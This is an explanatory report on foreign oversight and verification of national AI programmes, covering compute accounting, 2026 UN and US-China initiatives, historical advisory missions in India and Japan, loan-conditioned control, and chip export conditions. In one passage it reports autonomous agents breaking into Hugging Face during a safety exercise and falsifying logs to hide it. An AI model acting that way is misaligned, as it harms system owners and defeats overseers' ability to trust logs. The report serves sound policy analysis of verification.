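# International Technical Oversight of a National AI Programme by Foreign Experts

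## What foreign oversight of a national AI programme means

In international technical oversight of a national AI programme, experts from other countries examine the artificial intelligence that a state develops or commissions. The team of experts is called a mission, and the state that receives it is the host state. A mission may last three days or several years. Its powers come from its mandate, the document that sets its task, duration and reporting line. Some missions only make recommendations. Others could, in principle, establish facts independently and tell other governments whether the host state has kept a promise, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

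A national AI programme here means all the AI development that a state runs, funds or directs. The simplest case is a state laboratory. The government employs the researchers, owns the computers and holds the records, so a single ministry can give an oversight mission access to all of them, or just as easily refuse access to any of them.

A state-funded consortium is harder to examine. Several universities and companies share a public grant and perhaps a public supercomputer. The ministry that pays may hold little more than the grant reports, while the computing centre keeps the technical logs and one partner keeps the finished model. The partners also use the same machines for their own work, which the state neither funded nor requested, so a mission has to know which work belongs to the programme.

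A national AI programme can also include private laboratories under state direction, where the government tells companies what to build, or on what terms, by contract, order or licence. The host government may itself be poorly informed about their work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that before Washington and Beijing could warn each other of serious AI incidents, each would need domestic rules obliging its companies to report them. Similarly, a government cannot declare to a foreign mission what its companies have not told it. A company that merely obeys general law falls outside the definition, but the boundary is open to dispute, for example when a firm sells the same model to the army and to the public, so the mission's mandate has to define it.

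A national AI programme may also run partly outside the host country. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A procurement executive at a Chinese technology company told the magazine Caixin that losing those centres left China's AI model industry "in a precarious position", as quoted in Sinocism's *APEC meeting; Xi-Putin-Trump trilateral; Xi-Trump meeting; Conference on Aging* (2026). An oversight mission with access to every building in China would have missed the AI work done in those centres.

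### What there is to examine

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer gives the model a piece of text, compares its prediction of what follows with what actually follows, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments of text. Further training then shapes the model for conversation, programming or other tasks. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a request to see them is about the most sensitive one a mission can make.

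During a long training run, engineers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they don't lose all their progress if hardware fails. Outsiders can also use a series of checkpoints as a record of how the run went, and a developer would find it laborious to forge a convincing record afterwards.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into all this, usually counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for the main training run is

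C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N the number of weights in use and D the number of text fragments, or tokens, that the model processes. A model with one trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens comes to about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If a treaty set a limit of 10²⁶, that model would pass with little to spare, and a generous round of further training could carry it over. Whether the further training counts is therefore a question for the people who draft the limit, and a mission cannot settle it on site.

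Training runs of this size need data centres, which are buildings full of specialised chips with the electricity supply and cooling to match. If one chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. That much hardware running for that long is hard to hide from someone on site. But a data centre runs many workloads, including training, experiments and serving finished models to users, and an electricity meter shows only that the machines are busy, not which workloads they are running.

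Developers also use models internally before they release them, sometimes for months. A mission that looks only at published models would miss this use, even though models can cause harm before release. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that in July 2026 nearly 700 autonomous agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps without a person directing each one, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. The agents ran on OpenAI models and falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. A mission that relies on a developer's logs therefore has to check whether the model altered them, as well as whether the developer did.

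### One claim under five kinds of oversight

People use "oversight" for at least five activities, and it is easy to promise one and deliver another. In the example used here, a host state has agreed with other states that nobody in its programme will train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and it now declares that nobody has.

An advisory mission helps the host improve its own oversight. It might recommend that officials count later rounds of training towards the limit, or that laboratories keep their logs for five years. The host may ignore these recommendations. The mission does not check the host's declaration, so its advice can be excellent even if the declaration is false.

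Peer review examines the host's reasoning more closely. Specialists from other countries read the host's account of how it counted, question the people who did the counting, and compare the method with their own. They may well catch an omission or an impossible figure. But they work from material the host prepared, so a host with a consistent set of invented figures could pass the review.

Supervision gives the mission power over decisions. Under a supervisory mandate, the laboratory would need the mission's signature before starting any run above, say, half the limit, and the mission could refuse or order a halt. This takes more authority from the host than any other form of oversight, yet it guarantees the mission fairly little knowledge of the programme. Supervisors decide only on the runs brought to them, and they may never learn of a run that a laboratory director starts without asking,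 in breach of the rules.

Monitoring is ongoing observation. Instruments at a named data centre record how hard the chips are working or how much electricity they draw, and the mission reads the record every month. A run of 96 days on 30,000 chips would stand out in that record. However, someone has to interpret the readings, and they don't cover runs in buildings without instruments.

Verification is the checking of a stated claim against evidence that the host does not fully control. The claim that no run exceeded the limit is hard to verify because confirming any number of permitted runs does not rule out a hidden one. The mission can still test the claim by accounting for the programme's computing capacity. If the programme has 50,000 chips of the kind described above, they can perform at most about 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the mission confirms workloads totalling 5.6 × 10²⁶,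 the remaining 0.7 × 10²⁶ is too little for those chips to have performed a hidden run above the limit that year. If it can confirm only 4 × 10²⁶, the remainder is enough for two. This method requires a true upper bound on what each chip can do, and care with runs that continue from one year into the next. Above all, it requires completeness, the assurance that the host's declaration leaves out no relevant site, chip or activity. A single undeclared data centre invalidates the result, however exact the accounts for the declared ones.

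Some promises are harder to check than others. A compute limit is fairly easy to check because large training runs leave physical traces, but a promise that models are safe is hard to check until somebody specifies a test for it. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how governments might turn broad goals for AI into "concrete, checkable claims". It discusses three complementary ways of checking them, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. It acknowledges that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that workable arrangements need more research and testing.

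### Why governments are discussing it now

On 21 September 2026, at the United Nations in New York, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Frontier models are the most capable ones at any given time. Twenty-two leaders, from 20 countries and the European Union, signed the call. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. In some recent arrangements, such evaluators work inside the developer. The leaders also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

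Commentators have tended to read the last request as stronger than it is. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), a comment piece in an Indian newspaper, describes a body that would "verify compliance", modelled conceptually on the IAEA. An institution could enable verification without verifying anything itself, for instance by publishing methods or accrediting laboratories for governments to use if they choose. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) records that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, kept to the softer wording when he endorsed the initiative. The statement is not binding, creates no agency and names no thresholds. The United States and China, whose programmes such a body would most need to examine, were not among the signatories who agreed to explore it at the launch, and neither were Britain and France, according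 to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

The idea has circulated within the UN for some time. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board argues in *Verification of Frontier AI Models* that trusted and confidential ways to check claims about frontier AI could lower the risk of an arms race. At the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN conference, a co-chair recalled that Guterres had stressed common methods to verify frontier systems, according to the United Nations transcript. The Stack (2026) reported that the conference is the midpoint of a consultation that began in January 2025, and that a panel of 40 experts convened in February 2026. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wants independent verification to replace self-reporting by developers.

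During President Xi Jinping's state visit in late September 2026, the United States and China set up their own "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (President Trump prefers that term to artificial intelligence) and agreed to open a communication channel for incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Its stated purpose was "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the White House did not define an incident (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

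Neither part of the arrangement amounts to verification. An exchange of views is at most informal peer review, and an incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report. Triolo thought that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely trigger for a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These thresholds differ, and without an agreed one the receiving government cannot tell whether silence means that nothing serious has happened. The channel may still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, which Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, says is its purpose.

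Bessent set out what he expected of the next round on 10 November: the two sides would share how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether the incident channel was working.

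Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but announced little that was concrete about AI. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to a report from the state news agency Xinhua carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account promised an action plan for the whole relationship, which officials had yet to write, and Washington had not published an account when Sinocism went out. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of their content, timetable or application, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent was more specific, saying the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched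 without a human being involved", as The Straits Times reported.

Neither KJZZ nor The Straits Times mentions a separate session of the dialogue or a working incident channel. Officials may have held a session quietly, or both governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange due by November. The military understanding is the most definite result, but outsiders could hardly check whether it is kept. The evidence of whether an officer took part in a decision is in the host's own command records, whereas a large training run draws megawatts of power that outsiders might detect.

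### Whether any mission has a right to verify

A general right to verify would let a foreign mission check claims about a state's whole AI programme without asking permission each time. The IAEA has something close to this for nuclear material in states with comprehensive safeguards agreements. None of the AI initiatives described above gives a foreign mission this right. The Call asks states to explore creating an institution, the UN's expert panel gives advice, and the US-China arrangement provides for talks and notification. None of them sets an agreed compute limit either, so the declaration in the example above would not currently be backed by any commitment.

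There is some further evidence that the gap is general. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding limits and an independent body to enforce them. Four months before that deadline, no such agreement existed, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). A confidential agreement between two governments may still exist, as may narrower rights over particular equipment, such as those a supplier state can write into chip export terms. But a foreign team that wants to examine a national programme today should expect to negotiate its powers with the host for each mission.

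## Advisory missions and the limits of their influence

A state usually requests foreign advice on a technology programme itself, agrees the experts' task, arranges their visits, receives their report and decides how to respond. Because the host state controls so much of the process, it risks little, and governments have invited such missions for decades. India received foreign help with a national AI programme in the 1980s, and enough time has passed to assess what that help achieved.

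### India's Knowledge Based Computer Systems programme

In September 1986 India began a five-year national programme in knowledge-based computer systems (KBCS). The best-known kind was the expert system, in which engineers wrote down a specialist's knowledge as rules that the computer applied to new cases. The government hoped to use knowledge-based systems in medical care, primary schools, industry and communication between speakers of India's many languages.

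In a parliamentary answer on 2 March 1988, K. R. Narayanan, a minister of state, gave the programme's budget as Rs 8 crore (80 million rupees), with US$5.25 million in assistance from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) (*Introduction of Knowledge-Based Computer System*, 1988). At about 13 rupees to the dollar, Rs 8 crore was worth some $6.2 million. UNDP therefore paid for nearly half the programme if its money was additional to that sum, or more than four-fifths if the sum already included it.

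Despite the donor's large share, Narayanan mentioned no foreign experts or outside review. The members of parliament had not asked about either, so his silence proves little. The programme's conference is better evidence of what foreigners did. *Knowledge Based Computer Systems* (Ramani, Chandrasekar and Anjaneyulu, 1990) collects the papers given there in December 1989. An international team of referees helped to choose them from 141 submissions, and academics from Amsterdam, Pennsylvania and London sat on a conference committee. One committee member, Robert Kowalski of Imperial College, also wrote a paper with two Indian colleagues that turned the central government's pension rules into a logic program. He was working on an AI application for the Indian state, but as a co-author. The foreign referees could recommend against a paper, but nothing in the proceedings suggests that any foreigner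 could stop a project or question its budget.

The proceedings also contain seven accounts of work at the programme's main centres, written by people from those centres. The volume's three editors wrote the account of the National Centre for Software Technology in Bombay, where they worked. In their preface, Ramani and colleagues mention these accounts separately from the papers that the referees selected, so the foreign referees may not have judged them.

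*The Knowledge-Based Computer System Development Program of India* (Saint-Dizier, 1991), a review written for *AI Magazine* by a French computer scientist, was the nearest thing to an outside assessment. A reviewer in his position could judge the published research, compare it with work elsewhere and say whether the choice of subjects made sense. He also had some familiarity with the programme, having contributed a paper on parsing to the 1989 conference. But writing a journal article gave him no right to inspect the accounts, question unwilling staff or return a year later to see whether officials were using a prototype. He would have had to take the centres' word for what the money had bought.

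Later claims of success also came from inside the programme. E. Balagurusamy directed the National Centre for Expert Systems, one of the programme's centres. At a UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) workshop in Hyderabad in November 1992, he listed complete expert systems that the programme had built for income-tax assessment, trade policy and civil service pensions, according to UNIDO's *Report on the Workshop on Industrial Applications of Expert Systems* (1992). Five of the 25 participants came from abroad, to exchange experience and show their own systems.

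The published record therefore shows foreign funding and foreign colleagues, but no foreign oversight. Some oversight may have taken place without being published. UNDP projects of the period often went through a tripartite review, in which the government, UNDP and the UN agency running the project jointly assessed progress, and the archives may hold one for KBCS. Such a review would still have left much for the Indian government to decide. In another Indian project, a consultant reporting to UNIDO asked two Indian ministries, as well as UNDP and UNIDO, to approve changes proposed by a tripartite review.

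### A consultant's mission from request to follow-up

India's Microprocessor Application Engineering Programme gives a closer view of foreign advisers at work because UNIDO sent it a series of consultants whose reports survive. The programme helped Indian industry put small computers into railways, steel mills and water plants. It was not an AI programme, but India's Department of Electronics ran it with UNDP money from April 1985, so the donor and the years largely match those of KBCS.

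The title of the UN (1985) document on UNDP's work in India for 1985 to 1990 describes that work as assistance "requested by the Government of India". Individual projects could also begin with an Indian request. In IISc's *My Reminiscences of Computer Aided Design Centre*, the computer scientist V. Rajaraman recalls that the Department of Electronics sent UNDP a proposal to support a centre for designing electronics by computer. A host that requests advice also chooses the subject, and it need not ask about anything it would rather keep private.

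Two British consultants, Eric Wightman and C. A. Hobson, had almost the same job description in 1987. Both had to learn about the use of microprocessors in Indian industry and about the aims, status and results of projects at the programme's centres. They also had to help the staff with their designs, train them, and write reports with recommendations to the Indian government. Learning the "results" of a project comes close to reviewing it, but the job descriptions did not ask the consultants to test what the centres told them or to account for the money.

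Hobson's instructions also put him "under the guidance of" the national project director and the chief co-ordinator, according to UNIDO's *Present development status and proposals for future advancement* (1988). The chief co-ordinator, Krishna Kant, directly ran the New Delhi centre, one of those Hobson assessed. Hobson concluded that New Delhi had made very good progress while some other centres had developed more slowly. He gave sensible reasons, including better-qualified staff and a co-ordinator who worked on nothing else, and there is no sign that Kant influenced his assessment. Still, a foreign government relying on that assessment would have reason to worry about the arrangement.

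The host's control was clearest in the visits. Hobson saw three of the programme's six centres. Two were in New Delhi and Pune, which were among the five cities named in his job description, and the third was in Lucknow, which was not. His first task was to judge how companies were using microprocessors, but he could not arrange enough visits to industry to do so. At Lucknow, one directorate of the railway research organisation did not reply to an invitation to meet him. None of this was necessarily concealment, since he lost four days to public holidays alone. But an adviser who has no right to see a site cannot tell whether a visit fell through because of scheduling or because the host did not want it.

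Consultants could sometimes add sites to their itineraries by asking. After Kant outlined Wightman's itinerary in 1987, Wightman requested a visit to the Bhilai steel mill, where the programme was automating a rolling mill. He told UNIDO (1987) that his hosts arranged the visit, although the round trip from the Ranchi centre took 48 hours. At the mill he saw for himself that workers had mounted and wired the sensors and laid the cables to the control room. The main item still missing was a display for the operator.

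When Wightman returned in November 1988, his job description again covered projects "in various centres", but he spent the whole mission at the Delhi centre. At Kant's request he lectured at an international seminar, compiled a report on Indian sensor manufacture and followed up earlier proposals, according to UNIDO's *Review of hardware and software projects at various Centres* (1989). This work was reasonable, but it left him less time to review projects.

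Wightman was also scheduled to go through his report with Kant before leaving India. Such a meeting lets the host correct errors, but it also gives the host a chance to soften the text before anyone else reads it. Wightman's conclusions were still fairly blunt. He found weak project direction and a lack of ability to "make things happen" on multidisciplinary projects.

Other consultants were equally frank. Bruce Taylor visited New Delhi, Bangalore and Pune between December 1988 and January 1989. In Delhi he found good oscilloscopes but no working probes for them, and so little solder that staff had to send out for more. He thought Pune's nine-month estimate for building a signal analyser was very optimistic. UNIDO's *Present development status and proposals for future advancement* (1989) contains these findings and 27 recommendations. Hobson showed by calculation that a data-logging system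 the railways wanted to install in a track-recording car could not reach the required data rates in the worst case.

An advisory mission can reach independent conclusions about what it sees. A competent engineer does not need inspection rights to notice that a design won't work. An AI adviser could likewise calculate that a laboratory could not have produced the model on display with the chips and dates it declared. But Hobson could not extend his conclusions to places he had not visited, and he warned that his recommendations might not apply equally to all six centres.

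Few outsiders could have used these reports at the time, because UNIDO prepared them for the Government of India and marked them "restricted". It released them to the public in 2016, for its fiftieth anniversary, when the microprocessors they discuss were obsolete.

India's response to the advice depended largely on who had to act. Wightman proposed a standard document for specifying each project, with its aims, design, schedule and list of materials. Kant could introduce that on his own authority, and Wightman reported that the programme would adopt it. A new building for the Pune centre required agreement between the central government and the state of Maharashtra, which owned the site. The central government would not build on land it might lose, and the state would not grant a 99-year lease. The plans dated from April 1986, but construction had not begun by January 1989, and Taylor could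 only recommend that the two sides meet.

Several UN experts considered how the programme could measure the flow of sandy water through open channels at a Delhi water plant that served 2.8 million people, but the problem persisted. When Hobson looked at the project in late 1987, an earlier UN expert had already reported on it in detail. Hobson went through the possible methods, and the centre drafted a letter asking a manufacturer about an ultrasonic sensor. A year later Taylor, at least the third UN expert to consider the problem, learned that the staff had not yet chosen a technique and were not yet buying the sensor. He pointed out that a government research station in Pune already had the expertise. UNDP had supported the station's work on such instruments from 1975 to 1983.

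A project to survey roads from an instrumented car made just as slow progress on recording bends automatically. In 1987 Hobson suggested several ways to do this, including a device on the steering. Taylor later found what appears to be the same system in field trials, with staff still entering the bends by hand.

The hosts did not necessarily ignore their advisers. Parts were hard to import and staff left for more secure jobs, and the advisers described both problems. In 1987 Wightman had called the lack of an Indian sensor industry a serious constraint. At the seminar in December 1988, delegates raised several points that he had made eighteen months earlier, so he attached his old recommendations to the new report. Another consultant also recommended stronger project management at Ranchi, in a separate report to UNIDO. He thought the engineers there already understood the theory and needed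 periodic advice from people who had run large projects.

Some success also came late. In March 1988 Wightman drew up proposals to raise productivity in the manufacture of rail coaches, but late equipment and a change of managers held them up. Then, in December, although nobody had compelled it to act, Indian Railways asked for pilot studies of all seven proposals, extended them to a second factory and invited him back for two months.

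### The IAEA's review of Japan's nuclear regulator

Advice to a regulator matters more because a regulator's weaknesses can lead to deaths. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service sends regulators from several countries to assess a host country's nuclear regulator against the agency's safety standards. The host invites the reviewers and assesses itself beforehand. The reviewers lack the treaty rights that the agency's safeguards inspectors have.

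In June 2007 one of these teams spent six days in Tokyo with Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency. The regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, checked the regulator's work and issued safety guides. The reviewers recommended that Japan clarify how the two bodies divided their roles, particularly in writing those guides. They also wanted the regulator's inspectors to have access to nuclear sites at any time, because Japanese law confined much of their work to set inspection periods.

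The experts were less critical of the regulator's independence. They judged that the regulator was in practice independent of the part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer.

When a tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi power station on 11 March 2011, the regulator was still part of the ministry and the two safety bodies still shared responsibility. Japan had gone almost four years without a follow-up review. In September 2012 it replaced both bodies with a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. The next review team, in January 2016, again recommended that inspectors have a right of entry at any time. Parliament changed the law in 2017, and the new inspection system took effect in April 2020, nearly thirteen years after the original advice.

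Japan would not necessarily have prevented the accident by following the 2007 report. The review team examined the regulator and did not recalculate how high a wave might reach the reactors. A separate agency might have been just as slow to demand a higher sea wall. But in 2012 the investigation commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded that collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator had contributed to the disaster. If that is right, the reviewers met the regulator at the centre of the problem and judged it independent enough, a failure they shared with the host. They had relied on what officials said about themselves in six days of meetings, which is a poor way to discover that a regulator habitually gives way to the company it regulates.

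An AI mission could make the same mistake. A host might show it a well-drafted law, a testing institute and a clear organisation chart. To learn whether the institute has ever delayed a model that a minister wanted, the mission would need records of particular decisions and, preferably, private conversations with the people who were overruled.

### AI bodies that advise today

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives advice without a host state. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and effects of AI by bringing together existing research. Its members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly asked them for an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it, and excluded military AI from their work.

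The panel has one advantage over the consultants in India, since no single government plans its work or reviews its draft. However, it makes no site visits and cannot enter a laboratory or demand a training log. If a state trained a powerful model in secret, the panel could discuss it only after someone else revealed it, and if the army commissioned the model, the subject might fall outside the panel's remit. The panel can still help a mission indirectly, for example by establishing which tests of dangerous capabilities scientists trust.

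UNESCO, the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation, assesses countries individually using its Readiness Assessment Methodology, published in 2023. The methodology helps governments apply the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021. Researchers, usually working with a national team, answer a long set of questions about the country's laws, society, economy, education and technical infrastructure. They might record whether it has a data protection law, how many people have internet access and how much AI research its universities publish. UNESCO then issues a country report with recommendations.

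Most of this information is public or comes from the government, which suits an assessment meant to find gaps in preparation. A ministry that learns it has no rules for buying AI systems has little reason to hide the fact, and may want the report to argue for a budget. But a country could have excellent laws and universities and still break a promise to limit its training runs, and the assessment would not reveal it.

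Pakistan's cabinet approved a national AI policy in July 2025, with a National AI Council to steer it. The government then decided to give international experts seats on the council alongside ministries, regulators and local specialists, according to Profit's *Government plans inclusion of international experts in National AI Council* (2026), which cites reporting by The Express Tribune. Officials wanted to make bureaucrats less dominant and the council more effective. In February 2026 the council did not yet formally exist, and the decision to broaden its membership was a key reason for the delay.

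A seat on such a council could be more useful than a consultant's six-week visit because members can follow a project over time, for example by asking in March what became of a promise made in January. Profit describes its task as overseeing the policy's implementation, so the council's foreign members would share in real oversight, but on Pakistan's behalf. Unless their terms of appointment provided otherwise, they would see what officials put before the council, could be outvoted by the ministries, and would have no authority to tell other governments what they had learned.

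Pakistan also has good reason to ask for advice, because it needs people who can plan a computing centre more than it needs inspectors to look for a hidden one. Only three of its universities reportedly have working high-performance computing facilities, and officials consider the telecom companies' data centres unsuitable for intensive AI work.

### The case for advice

An advisory mission needs little more than a willing host, money for a few airfares and an expert who can take time off work. Hobson covered three centres in about two months, without a permanent office, instruments to install or a treaty to negotiate. Missions tied to loans have more influence on a host, but they need a lender.

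Advisory missions can also leave skills behind. Andrew Norton told UNIDO (1988) that he spent two months of 1988 mainly with the Bangalore centre, where he lectured, reviewed projects and discussed designs with the staff. In Delhi, Taylor and the local engineers added graphics to a small computer. They wrote some basic routines together and defined a library of more advanced ones, which they gave to a group of engineering students. When Taylor returned four weeks later, the students had made what he called commendable progress. An AI mission might similarly teach a ministry's staff to estimate the compute used in a training run or to keep usable logs. A later verification mission would then have better records to check, although the same lessons would help a dishonest host fake records more convincingly.

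One objection to advisory missions is that a government can present a visit as proof that foreign experts approve of its programme, quoting the praise and ignoring the rest. The mission can make this harder by publishing its itinerary, the sites it asked to visit but did not see, and the questions that went unanswered. Hobson's report to UNIDO contained much of this information and could easily have been published for a wider audience.

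However, publication can give staff a reason to be less candid. Taylor thanked the staff for their willingness to help him, and at Pune he found them well aware of their projects' weaknesses. They could discuss failed products, vacant posts and missing equipment with him because he had come to help and his report would go to their own government. If he had been reporting to foreign governments on whether India was keeping a promise, they would have had good reason to tell him less.

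## Oversight accepted in return for loans, aid or chips

Foreign experts who have nothing to withhold depend on the host country's goodwill. The host is more likely to listen to them when a supplier makes their oversight a condition of something the country needs, such as a loan, aid or computer chips. The host accepts because going without would be worse. The experts then have power as long as the supplier can stop the next delivery and the host wants that delivery and cannot get it elsewhere.

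Governments made such bargains over money long before they made them over chips. The amount of control they gave to foreigners varied widely.

### Control in exchange for money

Edwin Kemmerer, a Princeton economist, had the least formal power. Between 1923 and 1931 he led small teams of specialists to Colombia, Chile, Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru at the invitation of their governments. Each team spent a few months in the capital and drafted laws for a central bank, a currency convertible into gold, a bank inspectorate and a government comptroller. No government had to enact these laws, but most did so quickly and with few changes, partly because New York bankers lent more readily to countries that had followed Kemmerer's advice. Colombia opened its central bank within months of his arrival in 1923 and then borrowed heavily abroad.

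But the bankers lent in return for new laws, which were a poor guide to how a government would spend the money. Kemmerer had no say in the spending once he had gone home. When the Depression cut export earnings and new lending dried up, governments lost their main reason to keep following his advice. By the end of 1933 all five countries had abandoned gold and defaulted on at least some of their foreign debt. The Depression would have strained them whatever he had recommended, and some of the institutions he designed still exist. But a chip supplier that asked a host only to pass an AI safety law would make the same mistake as the bankers.

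In 1922 Austria's currency was collapsing, and private lenders wanted other governments to guarantee any new loan. Under agreements signed in Geneva that October, a group of states led by Britain, France, Italy and Czechoslovakia offered to guarantee a loan of up to 650 million gold crowns. In return, Austria accepted a commissioner-general from the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. Alfred Zimmerman, a former mayor of Rotterdam, took up the post in December. He controlled the account that held the loan, and the government had to show him its monthly budget before it could draw on the money. He could refuse withdrawals if the government fell behind on the reforms it had promised, which included dismissing 100,000 public employees.

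The government dismissed tens of thousands of people and balanced its budget sooner than the plan required, though unemployment stayed high. This weakened Zimmerman, because without a deficit the government had less need of the next instalment. The government resisted the further cuts he wanted, and League control ended in June 1926. When Austria's largest bank failed in 1931, the country needed another international loan and accepted a League representative again.

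In Liberia, foreign experts shared control of individual payments. After the civil war ended in 2003, audits gave donors reason to suspect large-scale theft under the transitional government, and the donors made further help depend on outside control. In September 2005 the government signed the Governance and Economic Management Assistance Program, which placed foreign experts in the central bank, the finance ministry and state enterprises such as the port authority and the main airport. Many of these experts had a power of co-signature, so a payment was valid only if both the expert and the Liberian manager signed for it. Before approving a fuel bill, for example, an expert could ask for the contract and the delivery note, and refuse to sign if they did not match.

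Liberia's government revenue more than doubled over the next three years. Peace and a newly elected president committed to fighting corruption probably explain part of the increase. The programme wound down as Liberia neared the cancellation of most of its foreign debt in June 2010. Even diligent co-signers could not stop an official from selling timber rights for cash, because such a sale did not need a second signature.

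### American chips in the Gulf

The nearest AI equivalent is the supply of American chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. Both countries want to become centres of AI computing, but they depend on foreign companies, mainly Nvidia, for the most advanced chips. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls these exports, and its licences can set conditions on who may use the chips after delivery and for what.

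BIS tried to standardise this kind of permission in October 2024. *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let foreign data centres apply for approval in advance and then receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Companies in the validated end-user programme had to let US officials visit to check compliance. BIS abolished the data-centre scheme in November 2026, so the terms for most of the Gulf's chips have come from individual negotiations.

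On 19 November 2025, the US Commerce Department approved Nvidia chip sales to G42, based in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, based in Saudi Arabia (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. According to the department, both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would monitor compliance. BIS was still discussing the requirements with the companies when it announced the approvals, so some details may not have been settled.

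US law keeps information about individual export licences confidential by default, so outsiders can learn the general subjects of the conditions but not what a visiting official may open, copy or ask at a particular site. The Saudi negotiations covered where the chips would be stored, who would have which level of access, and what network they would join, according to Al Majalla's *Buying a brain*. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged Washington to publish the requirements for G42 and Humain. Publication is possible, since BIS set out its conditions, including customer checks and independent laboratory testing, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) when it eased the sale of certain chips to China in January 2026.

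In July 2026 the United States stopped requiring licences for much of the UAE's programme. The new rule (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, receive advanced chips without a licence. G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, can do the same in the UAE. Every end user of a shipment, not just the purchaser, must be on the approved list (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). BIS's separate rules against prohibited uses and users still apply.

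The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. Under the rule, they are expected to become US companies by then or apply again. BIS can use the deadline as leverage, but it has given up the chance to attach security conditions to a licence for each new shipment. It may have obtained private promises instead.

The rule credits the UAE with good export controls, but it also cites trade, investment and Emirati support for the US war against Iran. These reasons for the change had little to do with data-centre security. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the UAE had carried out dozens of airstrikes and that its officials lobbied the White House directly after the war began. Because the US also needed the UAE's support, it had less leverage as the chip supplier. Saudi Arabia did not receive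 the same status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*.

Leverage over chips also differs from leverage over a loan paid in instalments, because chips already delivered keep working even if the supplier refuses to sell more. The supplier can still withhold repairs, software updates and the newer chips the owner will want in a few years. In November 2026, the BIS rule that limited Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres also restricted the use of chips already in place. A data centre that begins using its existing chips to provide the restricted access now needs BIS authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

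The restriction applies when a data centre provides companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS calculates the units for each chip roughly as follows:

units = peak speed (trillions of operations a second) × bits per operation

An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives roughly 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes the same figure to TechCrunch. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in training, 750 of them would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The threshold can therefore cover customers who rent far too little compute for a training run of that size.

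### Who does the checking

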